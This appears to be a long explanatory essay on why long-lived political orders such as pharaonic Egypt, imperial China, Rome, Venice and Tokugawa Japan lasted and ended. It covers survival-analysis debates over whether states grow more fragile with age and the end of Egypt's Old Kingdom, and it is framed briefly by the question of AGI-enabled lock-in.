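# Long-lived political orders in history: why they lasted and why they ended

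## What counts as one political order, and when does it end?

A political order is a lasting arrangement of who rules, by what rules, and on what grounds they claim obedience. It can outlive a government and often outlives a ruling family. Egypt had pharaohs for about three thousand years, and China had emperors for more than two thousand. The political orders of Rome, Venice and Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (hereditary military rulers) were shorter, but still long by most standards. The table gives the usual dates.

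| Case | Beginning | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharaonic Egypt | c. 3100 BCE: one king rules both Upper and Lower Egypt | 30 BCE: Rome annexes the country | c. 3,070 years |
| Imperial China | 221 BCE: the king of Qin unifies China and takes the title of emperor | 1912: the last emperor abdicates | 2,132 years |
| Rome | 509 BCE: traditional founding of the Republic | 476 CE in the West: a general deposes the last emperor in Italy; 1453 in the East: the Ottomans take Constantinople | 984 years (West); 1,961 years (East) |
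| Venice | 697: traditional election of the first doge, the republic's head of state | 1797: the republic dissolves itself under French threat | 1,100 years |
| Tokugawa Japan | 1603: Tokugawa Ieyasu becomes shogun | 1868: forces acting in the emperor's name overthrow the shogunate | 265 years |

Some starting dates are uncertain. Most scholars put the first Egyptian dynasty at about 3000 BCE, but radiocarbon dating allows a start as early as 3200, and the Turin King List, an ancient Egyptian roll of kings, implies 3100, give or take 150 years. The date for Venice is even less certain. No contemporary source mentions its supposed first doge, Paolo Lucio Anafesto, whose story goes back to a chronicle from the early eleventh century. The first doge whom historians accept took office in 726, and Venice gained recognition as independent in practice only in 840. Counting from 840 instead of the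 traditional 697 shortens its span by 143 years.

The history of long-lived political orders can help us judge how long a government that ran on artificial general intelligence (AGI) might last. AGI here means AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Human rulers die, their heirs want different things, and their officials sometimes disobey. A government that ran on AGI might avoid some of these problems, and its arrangements might then last far longer than any dynasty has. This is called lock-in, meaning an event after which an important feature of the long-term future is far less uncertain than before. How seriously to take the idea depends partly on what ended earlier orders.

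### Terms

The term "state" is narrower than "political order". *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024), which compiles the lifespans of more than 440 states, defines a state as a set of central institutions that coercively extract resources from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. Kemp adds that statehood comes in degrees. Qin, the kingdom that unified China, had a high degree of it. *States and Wars* (Chen and Ma 2023) describes how Qin officials registered farmland and households so that they could tax and conscript people directly.

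A dynasty is a line of successive rulers, usually from one family. The Ptolemies, a Greek-speaking family, held the Egyptian throne from 305 to 30 BCE, and the office was already about 2,800 years old when they took it over. Egypt's Twenty-eighth Dynasty had only one king, Amyrtaeus, who reigned for about six years.

Succession is the passing of supreme power from one ruler to the next. The Venetians elected each doge for life through an elaborate series of votes. Rome never had a settled rule for choosing emperors. *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, a statistical study from 2020, found that an emperor ran a very high risk of violent death just after taking the throne. The risk fell until about the thirteenth year and then rose quickly.

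The elite are the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, such as generals, high officials, great landowners and lords. In Tokugawa Japan the most important of them were the daimyo, lords who governed most of the country as their own domains.

State capacity is a government's ability to raise revenue and carry out its decisions. The economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama, quoted in the podcast Economics Detective (2017), also include providing public goods. A capable state need not be large or harsh, and an absolute monarchy can have a thin administration, as China did under its last dynasty, the Qing. *Size and dynastic decline* (Sng 2014) shows that the Qing taxed and administered lightly between 1700 and 1850, especially in regions far from Beijing.

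Sng explains light taxation by the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of making a delegate act for the person who appointed him when that person cannot see everything he does. An emperor who could not watch his magistrates had to expect them to take extra money from taxpayers for themselves. A high official tax on top of that might start a revolt, so he kept the official tax low. In *Asia's little divergence*, Sng and Moriguchi (2014) extend the idea to compare China with Japan before 1850, on the hypothesis that the problem worsens as the territory grows. This work starts from the theory, and the pattern of light taxation fits it but does not rule out other causes.

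Legitimacy is a general belief that the ruler has the right to rule. In 1864 Zeng Guofan, a Chinese official who had raised his own army, captured the Taiping rebels' capital and saved the Manchu Qing dynasty from a revolt that its own forces had failed to stop. His army could by then rival the dynasty's, but he disbanded it within months. Chen and Ma attribute this to his faith in the rule of a single emperor, Manchu or not. Caution would also explain it, and explanations based on legitimacy often face this problem because nobody can observe a belief directly.

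Collapse is the loss of central government together with much of the administration, trade or population it supported. The western Roman provinces in the fifth century are the standard example. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter instead defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity, a definition that Roman (2023) adopts as a starting point in *Theories and Models*. By that definition, a society could collapse while most of its farmers went on eating as before. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, prefer to define it as a hard-to-reverse loss of the capacity to carry out basic functions, which ties the word to harm.

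The word "collapse" can also mislead by suggesting something sudden. Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, cites a radio report that drought had finished off the Maya about 1,100 years ago. The scientific paper behind the report described a complex process that took two centuries.

### What lasts, and how it ends

What lasts can be a ruling house, a set of institutions or a body of ideas, and in one country these can have very different lifespans. The Tokugawa were a ruling house. Venice had none, since its doges came from many families, but its Great Council, the assembly at the base of the constitution, met from 1172 until 1797. China is the best case of ideas outliving everything else. The country broke up when the Tang dynasty fell in 907, but the belief that all of it belonged under one ruler survived. Chen and Ma argue that this belief and the practice of governing through appointed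 officials outlasted the conditions that first produced them.

The ways political orders end vary just as much. Sometimes only the ruling family changes. In 220 CE the last Han emperor abdicated in favour of Cao Pi, whose father, a warlord, had controlled the emperor. Chinese usurpers often presented such handovers as voluntary. Sometimes an outside power conquers the country, as Rome conquered Egypt and France conquered Venice. And sometimes the government collapses and no successor can run what it ran.

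Real endings mix these. In 1644 rebels took Beijing from the Ming dynasty, and a Manchu army from beyond the Great Wall then took it from the rebels. This ended the Ming house but was closer to an interruption for the institutions, since the Manchus, as the Qing dynasty, kept Beijing as their capital and brought Chinese officials into the government. The date is also a convenience, since the Qing had proclaimed their dynasty in 1636, Ming princes held out in the south until 1662, and loyalists on Taiwan fought on until 1683.

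Any list of end dates has to combine different kinds of endings. Kemp acknowledges that the dates in the MOROS compilation include full collapses, changes of political form such as Rome's move from Republic to Empire, and mere changes of dynasty, and hopes to separate them in later versions. It is therefore somewhat unclear what an average lifespan calculated from such a list measures.

### Choosing the unit

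How long a political order lasted depends on what one counts as a single order, and that choice can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

Egypt shows most plainly that the length of a political order depends on what is counted. If the kingship is counted, Egypt had one order that lasted about three thousand years. If dynasties are counted, it had about thirty, which lasted a century each on average. The dynasties come from Manetho, an Egyptian priest who wrote in Greek in the third century BCE, and scholars still use his numbering. Their exact number is uncertain because some ruled side by side in different cities and the Seventh may never have existed. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, historians grouped the dynasties into an Old, a Middle and a New Kingdom with "intermediate periods" between them. The longest of these stretches lasted about five hundred years.

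The three-thousand-year figure also depends on accepting foreigners as pharaohs. Persian kings ruled Egypt from abroad for over a century after 525 BCE, and the Ptolemies were Greek. Ending the count with the last native dynasty, which fell in about 342 BCE, shortens it by three centuries. If the order lasted as long as the role of pharaoh did, the figure could be some centuries longer, since Egyptian temples went on depicting Roman emperors as pharaohs.

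For China, the two ways of counting lead to different theories. In *The everlasting empire*, Pines counts one empire of 2,132 years whose basic institutions and culture survived civil wars, rebellions and foreign occupation intact. Taken separately, the dynasties look much more fragile. The Qin lasted fifteen years, the Tang 289, the Ming 276 and the Qing 268. None lasted much more than 300 years unless one counts generously. The Song reach 319 if one includes the century and a half after they lost the north, and the Han pass 400 if one ignores the interruption by the Xin dynasty, which held the throne from 9 to 23 CE.

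China was not always unified, either. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, report that a single authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 years between 0 and 1800, a little over half the time. One long gap ran from 220 to 581. Scholars disagree about the length of the next one. Chen and Ma count 364 years from the fall of the Tang in 907, because the Song shared the territory with rival empires to the north. Wang (2014), in *Ideology and the Longevity of the Chinese Empire*, a review of Pines's book, counts the founding of the Song in 960 as a reunification, which shortens the gap to about half a century.

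The number of states likewise depends on the territory studied. Chen and Ma use the borders of 1820, which include much of the steppe, and count 134 regimes between 221 BCE and 1911. Ko and colleagues study the farming country south of the Great Wall, start at the year 0, and count fewer than eighty.

Wang's main criticism of Pines, which bears on all five cases, is that Pines does not separate the question of why the empire was so durable from the question of why it kept coming back. The Qin, for example, did not revive the empire, because they founded it, and did not sustain it, because they fell after fifteen years. The objection is fair. A study of how rulers hold on to power should count dynasties, and many of China's failed. If the question is why people rebuild the same kind of government after it falls, the unit to count is the empire, but that leaves only one case, which cannot show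 which of the empire's features led people to rebuild it.

Rome kept its name while its constitution, capital, religion and language of government changed. Augustus turned the Republic into a monarchy in 27 BCE. Constantine gave the empire a new capital at Constantinople in 330, Theodosius made Christianity the official religion in 380, and by the seventh century the government in the East worked in Greek instead of Latin. Its subjects still called themselves Romans when Constantinople fell in 1453. The name and a chain of governments, each taking over from the one before, lasted nearly two thousand years, but no single constitution lasted that long. The Republic lasted 482 years, and the line of emperors in the West about five hundred.

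Researchers who work with statistics have to decide where one political order ends and the next begins before they can count anything, and they decide differently. Seshat, a large databank of past societies, splits the Roman Republic into three units. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) joins them, on the grounds that the culture and most of the institutions carried over, but keeps a break in Egypt between the Ptolemies and the Romans. It has two lists of continuous societies, one by culture and one by political institutions. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* stops at Theodosius and leaves out the later rulers in Constantinople, whom historians call Byzantine emperors. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a single curve to the Qing and the Republic of China from 1600 to 1979, a period that includes the revolution that for Pines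 ended two millennia of empire.

Venice and Japan are smaller examples of the problem. Kemp leaves Venice out of the MOROS data, along with 29 other societies whose dates or statehood were too doubtful. The Tokugawa shogunate ruled Japan for 265 years, but shoguns had governed on and off since the twelfth century, in the name of an imperial family that was far older and is still on the throne.

One way to avoid the choice is to follow a place. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) takes fixed regions from Seshat and records, century by century, the population, territory and largest city of whatever society held each one. This works well for tracing how societies grow and shrink in scale. It is of little use for measuring lifespans, because a region never ends and a dynasty as short as the Qin hardly shows up in data with one observation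 per century.

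## How long do states usually last, and do they grow more fragile with age?

The states and empires on researchers' large historical lists lasted between two and three centuries on average. Researchers agree much less about whether a state grows more fragile with age. If states age as people do, very few can last beyond a certain limit. If the yearly risk of ending does not rise with age, a state is in no more danger in its thousandth year than in its tenth, and one with a low enough risk could last almost indefinitely.

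### Survival curves and hazards

The usual method here is survival analysis, which began in medicine as a way to predict how long patients would live. Its survival curve gives the share of a group still alive at each age. Its hazard curve gives the chance, at each age, that a surviving member dies within the next year. If 80 of 100 states reach the age of 100 and one of them ends in the following year, the hazard at that age is 1 in 80, not 1 in 100, because the other 20 had already ended. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) explains that either curve can be calculated from the other.

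A person's risk of death changes greatly with age. The day of birth is the most dangerous day, according to Our World in Data's *How do the risks of death change as people age*. The risk then falls quickly, rises again in adolescence and grows exponentially through adulthood. Naked mole rats are an exception among mammals because their risk hardly changes with age.

The simplest case is a constant yearly hazard, h. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − h, and the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, which is very close to e^(−ht) when h is small. Lifespans that follow this curve have an exponential distribution. Their average is 1/h years, and half of them end within about 0.69/h years.

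Statisticians call this distribution memoryless. A state that has lasted 200 years has the same chance of lasting another 100 as a new state has of reaching 100, so a state's age doesn't help predict its end. *A survey of tests for exponentiality with application to historic data* (2018) notes that no other distribution has this property. Testing whether lifespans are exponential is therefore the same as testing whether the hazard is constant. A quick visual check is to plot the survival curve with a logarithmic vertical axis, where an exponential curve is a straight line and ageing bends it downwards.

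### Arbesman's 41 empires

Samuel Arbesman applied the idea to empires in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), using the political scientist Rein Taagepera's figures for 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their durations roughly followed an exponential distribution, so on this evidence a 200-year-old empire was as likely to fall in a given year as a 20-year-old one. Arbesman granted that more complicated formulas fit the data more closely, as Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports, but the exponential needs only one number.

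An average lifespan of 220 years means a state has a 1 in 220 chance of ending each year, which adds up to a 37% chance over a century. Half of all states would be gone after about 150 years. About 10% would reach 500 years, and about 1% would reach 1,000.

At the same rate, 30% of states would last as long as the Tokugawa shogunate did. Fewer than 1% would match Venice's traditional 1,100 years, about 1 in 16,000 would match imperial China, and roughly one in a million would match pharaonic Egypt. But the rate was calculated for single states, so it does not apply to Egypt's kingship, which outlived several states and came back after each had fallen.

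For an even chance of lasting a million years, a state would need a yearly risk of ending of about 1 in 1.4 million, some 6,600 times lower than Arbesman's rate. The risk would have to stay that low throughout, because a single century at Arbesman's rate would cut the chance from one in two to about one in three.

The list of empires reprinted in Discover matches these odds well for most lifespans. If the risk of ending stayed the same with age, about 15 of the 41 empires should have ended within a century and about four should have reached five hundred years. In fact, 14 lasted less than a century and four reached five hundred years: Egypt's Old and New Kingdoms, Parthia, and Elam, a kingdom in what is now Iran.

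The match fails for very short lifespans: about eight of the empires should have lasted under fifty years, but only one did, the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia. Either young empires were safer than older ones, which would be a form of ageing, or short-lived empires seldom got onto the list. The second explanation is plausible because the list dates each empire from its "adulthood" rather than its founding. On the list, Rome starts at the year 0 and lasts four centuries. The Byzantine Empire starts in 395 and lasts 350 years, which would put its end around 745, seven centuries before Constantinople fell. These durations look more like an empire's time at full strength, so an empire that broke up before reaching that point would not appear.

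### Other evidence for a constant hazard

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti 2025, *Cliodynamics*) repeated the test with a database of 168 empires from the past five thousand years. The database counts the Roman and Byzantine Empires as one entity each but splits China by dynasty. The empires lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310. The median and standard deviation are close to those of an exponential distribution with the same average, in which the median would be about 0.69 of the average, or 207 years, and the standard deviation would equal the average.

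A formal comparison of the data with the exponential curve gave a p-value of 0.71, meaning that if the curve were exactly right, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about 71% of the time. Ciliberti acknowledges that the test found no evidence against the exponential but did not prove it. The test is also somewhat lenient, because the curve's average was estimated from the same data. Correcting for this would lower the p-value, though probably not close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

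The number of very long-lived empires also fits a constant hazard. With an average lifespan of 298 years, about six of the 168 should last more than a thousand years, and five did, including Venice. But the individual lifespans are uncertain: Ciliberti has Elam lasting around 2,000 years, twice as long as Arbesman's list does.

Empires can change with age even if their risk of ending stays constant. Ciliberti estimated the size of each empire by counting the modern countries it covered, and found that empires lasting less than three centuries tended to grow to their largest size and stay there until they ended. Those that lasted longer usually shrank before the end. Larger states do not seem to last longer. *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities from 3400 BCE to 2024 CE, includes nearly 700 that lasted at least fifty years and held at least 100,000 square kilometres. Most of them,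 including the largest, lasted only a few centuries.

The reigns of rulers can also have a constant hazard. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, studied the Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 and found that reigns ended at the same rate however long they had already lasted. Half were over within ten years, which implies a hazard of about 7% a year, fifteen times that of Arbesman's average empire. The length of a reign did not depend on the emperor's age when he took the throne. The researchers ran two further tests of whether a mixture of different kinds of reign had only made the hazard look constant, and kept their conclusion. They infer that a stable society does not need a stable ruler. The Roman emperors' risk of violent death, by contrast, was not constant.

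The evidence on whether dynasties grow more fragile with age is mixed. *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2012) fitted a Weibull distribution to the lifespans of dynasties. In this distribution, the hazard is proportional to age raised to the power m − 1, so it is constant when m is 1 and rises with age when m is above 1. For 31 Chinese dynasties, m was 0.999, which means almost no change in hazard with age. For 28 Egyptian dynasties, m was 1.423, which means that a dynasty twice as old had a hazard about a third higher.

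With so few dynasties, the Egyptian estimate could easily be off by 0.2. Chen and colleagues then merged the two sets, got 1.15, and suggested that dynasties in general go through an ageing process. They justified the merger with tests that found no significant difference between the two countries, but tests on samples this small can detect only a large difference. The Chinese figure on its own counts against their conclusion.

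### The case for ageing

The main evidence that states grow more fragile with age comes from Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023). *The vulnerability of aging states* analysed 324 pre-modern states from MOROS, a dataset built by co-author Kemp. The risk of a state ending rose steeply over about the first two centuries after it formed, then stayed roughly level. The same analysis of 291 polities from Seshat found the same pattern.

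States age differently from people. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* points out, so hardly anyone lives past 100. A state's risk of ending stops climbing, so a few states can last far longer than the rest. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes the study's conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth", which fades over about 200 years. This describes the pattern better than the headline's "shelf life", which implies an expiry date, because in this analysis a 600-year-old state is at no more risk than a 300-year-old one.

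Kemp explains in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the trend remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which tend to be shorter-lived because succession disputes break them up. The researchers also used both early and late estimates for each state's beginning and end, since historians can reasonably date the end of the Byzantine Empire to 1453, to the crusaders' sack of Constantinople in 1204, or to its large territorial losses in the seventh century.

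Chi Xu, another co-author, adds in the university's announcement that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years, and takes this to reflect the general pattern. The limit is weaker evidence than it looks. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the average Chinese dynasty lasted about 97 years, counting the two halves of the Han and of the Song separately. If dynasties had that average lifespan and did not grow more fragile with age, there would still be about a one in four chance that none of 31 would pass 300 years.

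Other claims that states grow more fragile with age have weaker evidence. In *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, Harper took 87 civilizations from a list that Kemp published in 2019 and concluded that their risk of ending stays low for most of their lives and then climbs sharply, as the risk of death does in humans. Harper gives their median lifespan as about 840 years, but the curve fitted to the same lifespans has a median of about 240 years. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and the late climb in risk is doubtful too.

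*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* assumes that empires age, with an administrative burden that grows exponentially until it outweighs the gains of expansion. It fits the resulting curve to the territory of fourteen empires. Because the curve must rise, peak and fall, and the sample contains only empires that did so, a good fit cannot show whether an old empire is more likely to end than a young one.

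The way the researchers prepared their data also makes decline look more gradual. They smoothed out drops in area that they thought were probably quirks of reporting, including the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil became independent in 1822. The same curve also fits Nazi Germany, which lost its empire within a few years because it lost a war.

### What the lists leave out

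The rising risk with age that Scheffer and colleagues found could come partly from which states are in the data. MOROS includes only polities whose institutions could work without relying on their ruler's charisma and that ruled continuously over more than one city. A regime that fell apart when its founder died would often not qualify. If many such regimes are missing, young states will look safer than they were.

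*Cliophysics*, a study of how long modern political regimes last, gives this concern some support. It found that in many countries the risk of failure was high at first, then settled, and later rose again. If ancient states followed a similar pattern, many would have been short-lived, and many of those would have been poorly recorded. Ciliberti's database does include some states that lasted only a few years, such as Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom, and it shows no sign that young states were less likely to end than older ones.

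Leaving out short-lived regimes could explain why states have a low risk of ending in their first generation or two. It is unlikely to explain why that risk keeps rising for two centuries, unless historians are also slow to recognize new states.

Some very old states are also missing. Kemp left out city-states as a class, and the other exclusions include Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's data. So few states reach a great age that leaving out even two can noticeably raise the measured risk at those ages, which would make old states look more fragile than they were.

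MOROS also combines different kinds of ending. Changes of dynasty do not explain the result, since the trend remains when dynasties are excluded. But conquests and coups are still counted together, so a single hazard rate may cover several different risks. The risk of conquest might depend on the strength of a state's neighbours and not on its age, while the risk of a coup might rise or fall as a regime matures.

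The dates are conventions, which Kemp describes as rough agreement among experts who often do not define what they mean by the beginning or end of a state. Testing early and late dates accounts for disagreements about the year, but not for a shared habit such as dividing a long history into periods of two or three centuries because these make convenient chapters. That habit would produce few endings at young ages and many around 200 years, the same pattern as ageing. Whether historians do this often enough to matter is unknown.

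The agreement between the two databases is weaker evidence than it seems, because Seshat was one of the four main sources from which Kemp and a colleague built MOROS. Seshat's coding has also caused problems before. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) recounts how *Nature* in 2021 retracted a 2019 paper on the origins of moralizing gods, after other researchers showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and had been treated as evidence of absence. Start and end dates are easier to record than religious beliefs, so the risk of such an error is smaller here.

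### Fragile and sturdy states on the same list

Even a perfect list would be hard to interpret, because the states on it differ. Demographers call a person's risk of death relative to others in the population "frailty". *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of medieval London, warns that hidden differences in frailty distort the overall mortality pattern. Frailer people tend to die first, so the group of survivors is less frail at each later age.

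Suppose that half of all states are fragile and half are sturdy, and that both kinds become more likely to end as they age. A fragile state's yearly risk of ending is 1% at age 100, 2% at age 200, and so on. A sturdy state's risk is a tenth of a fragile state's at the same age.

| Age | Yearly risk, fragile states | Yearly risk, sturdy states | Fragile states' share of survivors | Yearly risk, all survivors |
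|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 47% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 39% | 0.45% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.2% | 14% | 0.46% |
| 300 | 3% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.35% |
| 400 | 4% | 0.4% | under 1% | 0.40% |

The overall risk rises for about a century and then stays around 0.4%, even though every state in the example keeps ageing. The risk would rise again later, once almost all the survivors were sturdy, but by then a real list would have few states left. Scheffer and colleagues' result has much the same shape, so their plateau does not show that states stop ageing after two centuries.

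Real states probably differ widely in how long they last. In simulations based on modern regimes, *Quantifying the `end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) found that the share of full autocracies surviving fell below 1% after 287 years, while the share of full democracies took 1,450 years to fall that far.

Mixing states with different hazards can hide ageing but can't create a false appearance of it. At any age, the slope of the overall hazard equals the average slope of the surviving states' individual hazards minus the variance of those hazards. Variance is never negative, so mixing can only lower the slope. If the overall hazard rises, the individual hazards must be rising on average, provided the list of states is sound. The rise over the first two centuries of Scheffer and colleagues' curve is therefore stronger evidence for ageing than the plateau is against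 it.

The same reasoning weakens the opposite finding, by Arbesman and Ciliberti, that the overall hazard is constant. If empires differ in strength, the overall hazard could stay constant only if the average empire grew more fragile with age at just the rate needed to offset the weak ones dropping out. That would be a coincidence, though a small one if empires differ only a little. Even so, a constant hazard for the whole group is not enough to show that each empire's risk was constant.

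### What would settle the dispute

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Scheffer and colleagues since 2023. Ciliberti's paper comes closest, since it reaches the opposite result, but it doesn't cite them.

Chance is unlikely to explain why their results differ. An estimate of the Weibull shape number from 41 empires has a standard error of about 0.12, so Arbesman's list could easily have been too short to show mild ageing. The error is about 0.06 with 168 empires and about 0.04 with 324 states. Samples that large should not give different answers about a steep rise in risk, so the difference probably comes from what the lists contain and how they date it.

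The easiest test would be to run the same analysis on both lists and then on only the states they share. If the shared states show a rising hazard with the MOROS dates and a flat one with Ciliberti's, the results differ because of the dates. If both sets of dates give the same result, the difference comes from the states that appear on only one list. A better dataset would use one rule for when a state begins and ends, include short-lived regimes and city-states, and record how each state ended, so that researchers could estimate separate hazards for conquest, internal takeover and collapse.

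Researchers can also measure fragility directly instead of inferring it from lifespans. In the BBC article, Kemp cites studies of the first farmers of Europe and of the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. Because these studies follow the same society over time, a mix of fragile and sturdy societies cannot explain the result. However, they show that societies weaken before they collapse, which might also happen to an otherwise healthy young society. To show ageing, researchers would need to find recovery slowing steadily over the life of states, including those that went on to last centuries more.

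Comparing dynasties within a single country also reduces the problem of mixing, because geography and much of the culture stayed the same from one dynasty to the next. Chen and colleagues found different results for China and Egypt, which have the longest such records. But each has only about thirty dynasties, and many of the Egyptian dates are uncertain.

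## How did Egyptian kingship return after each breakdown?

Egypt lost its central government three times before the Persian conquest, in the First, Second and Third Intermediate Periods, and each time the country came back under a single pharaoh. Geography explains part of the recovery, because whoever controlled the Nile could govern the whole country fairly easily. Egyptian beliefs also helped, because they let people blame a bad king without rejecting kingship. The recovery looks smoother than it was, since later Egyptians left many awkward rulers out of their records.

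### What supported the kings

Most Egyptians lived within a few kilometres of the river, with desert on both sides. Boats drifted north on the current and sailed south on the prevailing wind, so a king who held the river could send grain, stone or soldiers almost anywhere. The yearly flood spread fresh silt over the fields just before sowing. The Egyptologist Ellen Morris argues that this spared Egypt the build-up of salt in the soil that threatened other early states (in *The Evolution of Fragility*, Yoffee 2019). Deserts and dangerous waters around the river mouths made invasion difficult and also kept farmers in, since people who resented the king had nowhere better to go.

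Officials could judge the coming harvest from the height of the flood, and some flood records go back to about 3000 BCE, according to *Paleopathology of Human Tuberculosis and the Potential Role of Climate*. However, the early kings may not have taxed everyone. Müller-Wollermann (2014), in *End of the Old Kingdom*, cites recent work concluding that there was no overall tax system at that time and that the court lived on the produce of its own estates around the country.

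The king's main duty was to uphold maat, the right order of the world, which covered both justice among people and the regularity of nature. Morris points out that Egyptians had one word for the office of king, which was eternal and came from the gods, and another for the person who held it. If things went wrong, that person had failed to uphold maat, and a challenger could claim to be restoring it without arguing against kingship itself.

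Burial custom also helped new rulers take over. An old rule was "Let the possessions be given to him who buries", so a successor could strengthen his claim by giving the last king a proper funeral. Seal impressions connect the first king of the Second Dynasty with the burial of the last king of the First. Nearly three thousand years later Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, allowed Cleopatra a royal funeral.

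Temples and scribes passed the model of kingship from one reign to the next. Priests performed the daily rites in the king's name, whoever the king was, and temple walls showed him making offerings to the gods. Butzer (2012), in *Collapse, environment, and society*, notes that laments about life without a proper king became classics in the schools. New Kingdom scribes in training learned to write by copying descriptions of the disorder that had supposedly followed the Old Kingdom centuries earlier.

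### The end of the Old Kingdom

Morris dates an unbroken succession of pharaohs from about 2900 to 2118 BCE, nearly 800 years. Some of them survived serious trouble. One Second Dynasty king boasted of killing 48,205 northern enemies. In the Fourth Dynasty, Khufu's Great Pyramid required workers to set a block of about 2.6 tonnes every two minutes of daylight throughout his reign. Fifth Dynasty kings built much smaller pyramids and opened high offices to men outside the royal family. Morris thinks they were responding to discontent. This is plausible, but no record of the discontent survives, and other scholars explain the smaller pyramids by a shortage of money or good bedrock.

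Those reforms also gave more power to the provinces. By the Sixth Dynasty, most provinces south of Memphis, the capital, had a "great chief" from a local family, who often also ran the main temple. Sons inherited these posts, and some families supervised the local priests for up to eight generations. The chiefs controlled granaries and recruited soldiers, since the king had no standing army. Müller-Wollermann adds that most officials who collected taxes in the south had tombs near the capital before Pepi II's reign and in the provinces during it.

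The king relied on officials whose interests differed from his own, but it is less clear that this brought down the state. Morris argues that no governor came close to rivalling the king, who kept his estates in the fertile Delta and could still pay for expeditions abroad during most of the Sixth Dynasty. She also doubts Butzer's suggestion that tax exemptions for temples ruined the treasury. The surviving decrees cover only some institutions and often exempt them only from certain duties. One decree protected what was in effect a slum beside an old royal temple.

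The long reign of Pepi II is another traditional explanation. The Turin King List gives him more than ninety years, but the last dated inscriptions from his reign are from much earlier. They use cattle counts, which officials usually held every two years, and the last known count, the 32nd, was probably around his 64th year. If some counts were annual, his reign was even shorter. Sixty-odd years was still long enough to outlive many of his heirs and leave rival branches of the family. But at least ten viziers, or chief ministers, served him at Memphis, and a hereditary monarchy has to be able to function under a child or an invalid.

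After Pepi, the throne passed quickly from one obscure king to the next. Müller-Wollermann counts eighteen kings in the Eighth Dynasty, who together reigned for perhaps fifty years at most. Power then moved to a new royal house at Herakleopolis, south of Memphis, while provincial rulers in the south fought one another.

### The dispute over drought

Many researchers think that failed Nile floods caused this breakdown. *Dynamics of Catastrophic Collapse and Recovery of Egyptian Civilization 2200-2000 BC* (2003) argues for a strong version of this view, in which exceptionally low floods around 2150 BCE led to a sudden collapse and about forty years of famine and disorder before the provinces began to recover.

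The most famous texts are poor evidence for this. The *Admonitions of Ipuwer* describes empty storehouses and commoners giving orders, but the oldest known copy dates from about 800 years after the events, as the Egyptologist Thomas Schneider points out in Lawler (2015), *Did Egypt's Old Kingdom Die—or Simply Fade Away?*. Inscriptions from the period are more useful. Morris refers to 28 accounts by men who said they had protected their people from hunger. One of these men, a southern governor called Ankhtifi, described people starving because the Nile had failed.

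Such men had reasons to exaggerate. Demidchik argues that people at Dendera advertised their gifts of food mainly to justify monuments too grand for their rank. But Old Kingdom officials had claimed only in general terms to feed the hungry, and had never claimed to feed whole towns, so the new boasts probably reflect real shortages. We can't tell from the boasts how many people died, or whether hunger came before or after the government failed.

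Lake and river sediments are better evidence for the climate, because political motives do not affect them. Cores from Lake Tana in Ethiopia, the source of the Blue Nile, indicate a drought around 2200 BCE. Near Memphis, researchers found a metre of dune sand over former fields. A dry period therefore seems fairly certain, but its dates are approximate, whereas the kingship collapsed within a few decades. *Beyond megadrought and collapse in the Northern Levant*, a study of one site there, warns that rough coincidence in time does not establish cause.

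The archaeologist Nadine Moeller made a related criticism in 2005. She accepted that Egypt had become drier but judged the change long and gradual. She warned that researchers who already believed in a great drought might interpret uncertain layers to fit it. Some of the evidence she found convincing, from the island of Elephantine, shows low floods during the Sixth Dynasty, when the state was still working.

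Excavations in the south also count against a general catastrophe. Moeller found that towns such as Edfu and Dendera grew after the Old Kingdom declined. Corinne Duhig examined skeletons from the period and saw no signs of famine and no rise in violent deaths. Morris, however, cites injuries and higher death rates as evidence of unrest. A short famine might leave little trace in bone. The Delta, where a change in the flood would have mattered more, has produced too little evidence to settle the question.

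Schneider thinks the drying was slow enough for people to adapt, partly because local officials could respond to a bad harvest faster than a distant king. Morris replies that provincial granaries run out sooner than central ones and make it harder to send one region's surplus to another. She also asks why reunification took almost 150 years, when earlier crises had quickly produced a new ruling house. She thinks drought discredited the king as the people's advocate before the gods and as the keeper of their grain.

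This could explain why the monarchy fell, but it explains the long gap less well. Morris herself says that disastrously low floods rarely last more than a few years. Empty villages and dead plough animals would have prolonged the damage, though probably not for a century. Local rulers with their own soldiers and grain had little reason to submit until someone defeated them.

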